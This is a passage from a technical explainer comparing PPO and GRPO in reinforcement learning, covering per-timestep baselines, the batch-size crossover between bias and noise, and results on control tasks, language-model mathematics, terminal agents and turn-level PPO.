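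The comparison doesn't show how much of PPO's lead came from less noisy advantages. PPO updated the policy after 128 steps in each environment, while the other methods waited for complete episodes. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so PPO made about eight times as many updates from the same data. PPO also needed the 128-step segments to do well on HalfCheetah. Bootstrapping from the critic makes such short segments possible, so the critic allows more frequent updates in addition to making advantages less noisy.

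Groups of eight episodes generally did better than larger groups, and this mostly held when compared after the same number of updates. De Oliveira and colleagues suspect that comparing episodes within a group was unreliable, since their returns could differ because of the states they happened to visit rather than the quality of their actions.

### A baseline for each timestep

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, used a more detailed baseline, computed separately for each time step. For the action at step 50, their method subtracts the average discounted return from step 50 onwards, taken over all the parallel environments, from that episode's own discounted return from step 50 onwards. Actions in the same episode can therefore get different advantages. The rest of the algorithm is PPO. The table shows the average reward after 200 iterations on HalfCheetah and on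 LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game.

| Parallel environments | HalfCheetah, group baseline | HalfCheetah, PPO | LunarLander, group baseline | LunarLander, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 679 | −19 | −20 |
| 4 | 1,032 | 1,346 | 74 | 118 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 736 | 76 | 158 |
| 32 | 1,941 | 1,142 | 170 | 158 |
| 128 | 2,774 | 1,517 | 257 | 201 |

With 128 environments, the group baseline also did slightly better than PPO on CartPole and tied with it on a simple grid world. But these runs used 128 times as much data as those with one environment. For a fixed number of environment steps, fewer environments and more updates generally gave better results. The group baseline is therefore most attractive when simulation takes little compute. Each configuration had only four training seeds, and PPO kept standard settings that may not suit so many environments.

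A baseline that depends only on the timestep still ignores the state. If one robot is already falling, even its best action gets a low advantage because the other robots are upright. Chen and colleagues tried to correct this on LunarLander by averaging only over similar states at the same timestep. Narrow definitions of "similar" worked only with many environments, since otherwise too few episodes fell into the same group. A critic avoids this problem by generalizing between states.

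In *GR2PO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on larger budgets, from 80 million to 400 million steps. The method also divides by the standard deviation at each timestep. In the final evaluation over five seeds, it reached 96% of PPO's score on a four-legged robot, 84% on a two-legged one and 88% on a humanoid. A version that ranked actions by immediate reward failed on all three, which confirms that the comparison must include later rewards. Training without a critic took less time on two of the robots, but PPO improved faster early in some runs.

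These studies disagree about which method is better, but they also used very different amounts of data per update.

### Gradient direction and batch size

Jason Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* across more than 1,200 training runs, including 96 with language models.

| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pendulum and HalfCheetah | Problems with a checkable answer | Shell commands, scored by hidden tests |
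| Starting policy | Small random network | Qwen2.5-3B Base | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective and differed mainly in how they estimated advantages. Instead of clipping, the objective excluded any token whose probability had fallen below half, or risen above five times, its value at the time of the rollout. GRPO used groups of 16 rollouts, or smaller groups in the smallest batches, while PPO used one rollout per prompt. In the control tasks, the researchers gave the total reward only at the end of each episode, as in the language model tasks.

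Larger batches reduce the noise in a gradient but not its bias. Wei and colleagues measured both in terms of direction, because optimizers like Adam largely ignore the gradient's size. Let *g* be the true policy gradient and *ĝ* an estimate from one rollout. An estimator's alignment *c* is the cosine of the angle between its average and the true gradient. Its noise scale ν is McCandlish and colleagues' simple noise scale, with the estimator's average in place of the true gradient:

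$$c = \cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\, g\big), \qquad \nu = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat g)}{\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\big|^2}$$

An alignment of 1 means that the estimator points in the right direction on average. GRPO without division by the standard deviation has *c* = 1, because including a response in its own group mean shrinks the expected gradient without changing its direction. PPO with λ below 1 can have a lower alignment, because the critic's errors enter the advantages.

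If μ is the estimator's average, the expected squared length of a gradient from *B* rollouts is |μ|²(1 + ν/*B*), and its average component in the true direction is *c*|μ|. Dividing the component by the typical length gives the expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B,\, g)\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

As *B* grows, the noise disappears and the cosine approaches *c*, which no amount of extra data can raise. If PPO has both a lower alignment and a lower noise scale than GRPO, it can lead with small batches and fall behind with large ones. Setting the two cosines equal gives the batch size at which they cross:

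$$B^* = \frac{k\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1 - k}, \qquad k = \left(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\right)^2$$

As an invented example, suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 200, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. Then *k* = 0.64 and

$$B^* = \frac{0.64 \times 1000 - 200}{1 - 0.64} \approx 1222$$

| Rollouts per update | PPO's expected cosine | GRPO's expected cosine |
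|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1,222 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 16,384 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Less bootstrapping would make PPO less biased but noisier. With an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 400, PPO would keep its lead over GRPO up to a batch size of about 5,150 rollouts. Doubling both methods' noise scales would double this crossover batch size.

Longer tasks can raise the noise scale. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a plain policy gradient estimate is at most *CH*, where *H* is the number of actions and *C* bounds the average squared length of the gradient of one action's log-probability. These gradients are uncorrelated between steps, so their average squared lengths add up. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the noise grows with length.

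### How length and bootstrapping moved the crossover

Wei and colleagues used VAPO's length-adaptive λ to vary how much PPO relies on the critic. In a long rollout, the observed final reward has a weight of about 0.005% in the first action's advantage when bootstrapping is heavy (α = 0.1), 14% when it is moderate (α = 0.5) and 51% when it is light (α = 1.5).

The table shows how GRPO compared with each version. "GRPO from 256" means GRPO led at 256 rollouts per update and at every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means PPO no longer led at 256 or above, and the two were tied at the largest size. A lead counted only if it exceeded twice the standard error. The noise scales are averages over checkpoints from the control runs.

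| Task | GRPO's noise scale | Against heavy bootstrapping | Against moderate | Against light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | 13 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | 447 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | 533 | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | 144 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
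| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | 1,949 | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | 4,032 | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | Not measured | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not measured | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

Longer tasks and the more complex robot usually moved the crossover to larger batches. Lighter bootstrapping often delayed the crossover or removed it. In the control tasks, removing bootstrapping (λ = 1) gave nearly the same scores as light bootstrapping, so PPO's remaining advantage there came from using the critic as a baseline.

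To check the explanation, the researchers estimated the true gradient at fixed points in training from about 2 million rollouts. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and heavy bootstrapping reduced alignment more as training went on. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic usually reduced the noise but sometimes increased it.

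The noise scale did not grow in proportion to length. On Pendulum it rose 34-fold from 5 to 25 actions and then hardly changed up to 200, although the crossover with heavy bootstrapping moved from 256 to 65,536. The measurements also cover only single updates from a given policy, while the scores come from thousands of updates, during which the two methods can take different paths. The formula explains the direction of the trend better than the exact crossover.

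### Results on language models

The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two benchmarks of terminal tasks.

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
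| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal tasks | 128 | 29.1% | Not tested | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal tasks | 512 | 32.9% | Not tested | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal tasks | 2,048 | 38.9% | Not tested | 39.1% | 38.5% |

On mathematics, the best version of PPO scored 2.7 points higher than GRPO with 4 rollouts per update and 1.9 points higher with 16, but few developers train with batches that small. With 1,024 rollouts or more, only PPO with heavy bootstrapping clearly scored lower than the other methods. For short mathematics problems at ordinary batch sizes, GRPO and a well-configured PPO therefore differed little in accuracy.

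The terminal results are more relevant to current practice. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 rollouts, which are realistic sizes when one rollout can take 64 turns. SAO, for example, trained with batches of 128. But each score comes from a single training run. The researchers evaluated each final model eight times, which measures noise in the test but not variation between training runs.

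PPO's critics also received information hidden from the policy: reference solutions in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in terminal tasks. In mathematics, after step 100, the critic with the solutions explained 97% of the variance in returns at the last token, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic, but the policies' test averages differed by at most 0.3 points. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest, so PPO might do worse there with an ordinary critic.

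Each language setting used only one starting model. The policy's learning rate stayed at one millionth for every batch size, although other experiments found that it should rise with the square root of the batch size. A higher rate for large batches might have raised both methods' scores and moved the point at which they tied.

### When a critic saves computation

A critic adds computation to every update but can reduce the number of rollouts needed. On terminal tasks, PPO with moderate bootstrapping and 128 rollouts per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run needed 91 GPU-hours and the GRPO run 342.

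The 91 GPU-hours exclude about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. A developer who trained only one model would need about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. These figures are estimates for an efficient system, not actual running times. They also omit the processors that run the agent's commands. Including those would favour PPO further, because their use grows with the number of rollouts.

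With 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched both versions of PPO while using 18–29% less computation. On mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 rollouts had the highest average score of any run and used less computation than any run with a larger batch. A critic is therefore worth training when computation is limited or each rollout takes a lot of it, but adds little when a developer can generate enough rollouts for GRPO.

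The better choice can also change during a run as the critic improves. *EVPO* (2026) uses the critic's explained variance to decide at each step whether to use the critic or the batch's average return as the baseline. A negative value means that subtracting the critic's prediction leaves more variance than subtracting a constant, so the critic is adding noise. For example, if the returns have variance 1 and a poor critic's errors have variance 1.3, the explained variance is 1 − 1.3 = −0.3. On four language-model tasks, switching baselines when explained variance crossed zero did better than using either one throughout. EVPO must keep training the critic even when it isn't using it, so it saves no memory compared with PPO.

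### Whole turns as actions

For agents, the critic's usefulness also depends on what counts as an action. Ordinary PPO treats each token as an action, while *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's whole response in a turn as one. Its critic makes one prediction per turn, from the last token before the response, and every token in the response gets the same advantage.

The researchers argue that treating turns rather than tokens as actions makes the critic's task more uniform, because every step then adds one response and one reply from the environment. With tokens as actions, most steps add one token to the text, but the step after a response can add a whole web page.

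Treating each turn as an action also makes discounting and bootstrapping usable again. The best settings for turns were about γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. With these settings, the last residual in a ten-turn session is weighted by about 0.35 in the first turn's advantage. With tokens as actions, the researchers found that both values had to be 1, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero. A turn is more like a step in a control task than a token is, and values just below 1 work well in control tasks.

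Clipping becomes stricter, however, because it applies to the probability ratio of the whole response. If each of 100 tokens becomes 0.5% more likely, no token comes near PPO's usual limit of 20%, but the response becomes 65% more likely. If its advantage is positive, the response then stops contributing to the update.

The table compares average rewards on WebShop and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. "Crash" means training failed.

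| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, tokens as actions | PPO, turns as actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

When GRPO was stable, it did about as well as token-level PPO. To prevent the crashes, Li and colleagues tried removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more questions with fewer rollouts each. The first two changes didn't help, and the third only delayed the crash. They attribute the crashes to noisy advantages and to using the same advantage for every turn, which ignores differences between easy and hard turns.

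Wei and colleagues trained terminal agents successfully with GRPO, so these crashes don't show that it is unsuitable for agents in general. Batch size may partly explain them. Li and colleagues used 64 rollouts per gradient step on WebShop and 128 on Sokoban, at or below the smallest batch in the terminal experiments, at which PPO also clearly outperformed GRPO. Treating turns as actions made little difference on WebShop but raised PPO's reward on Sokoban by 19% with the 3B model and 29% with the 7B model. In Sokoban, one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so identifying the turn that caused a failure matters more.
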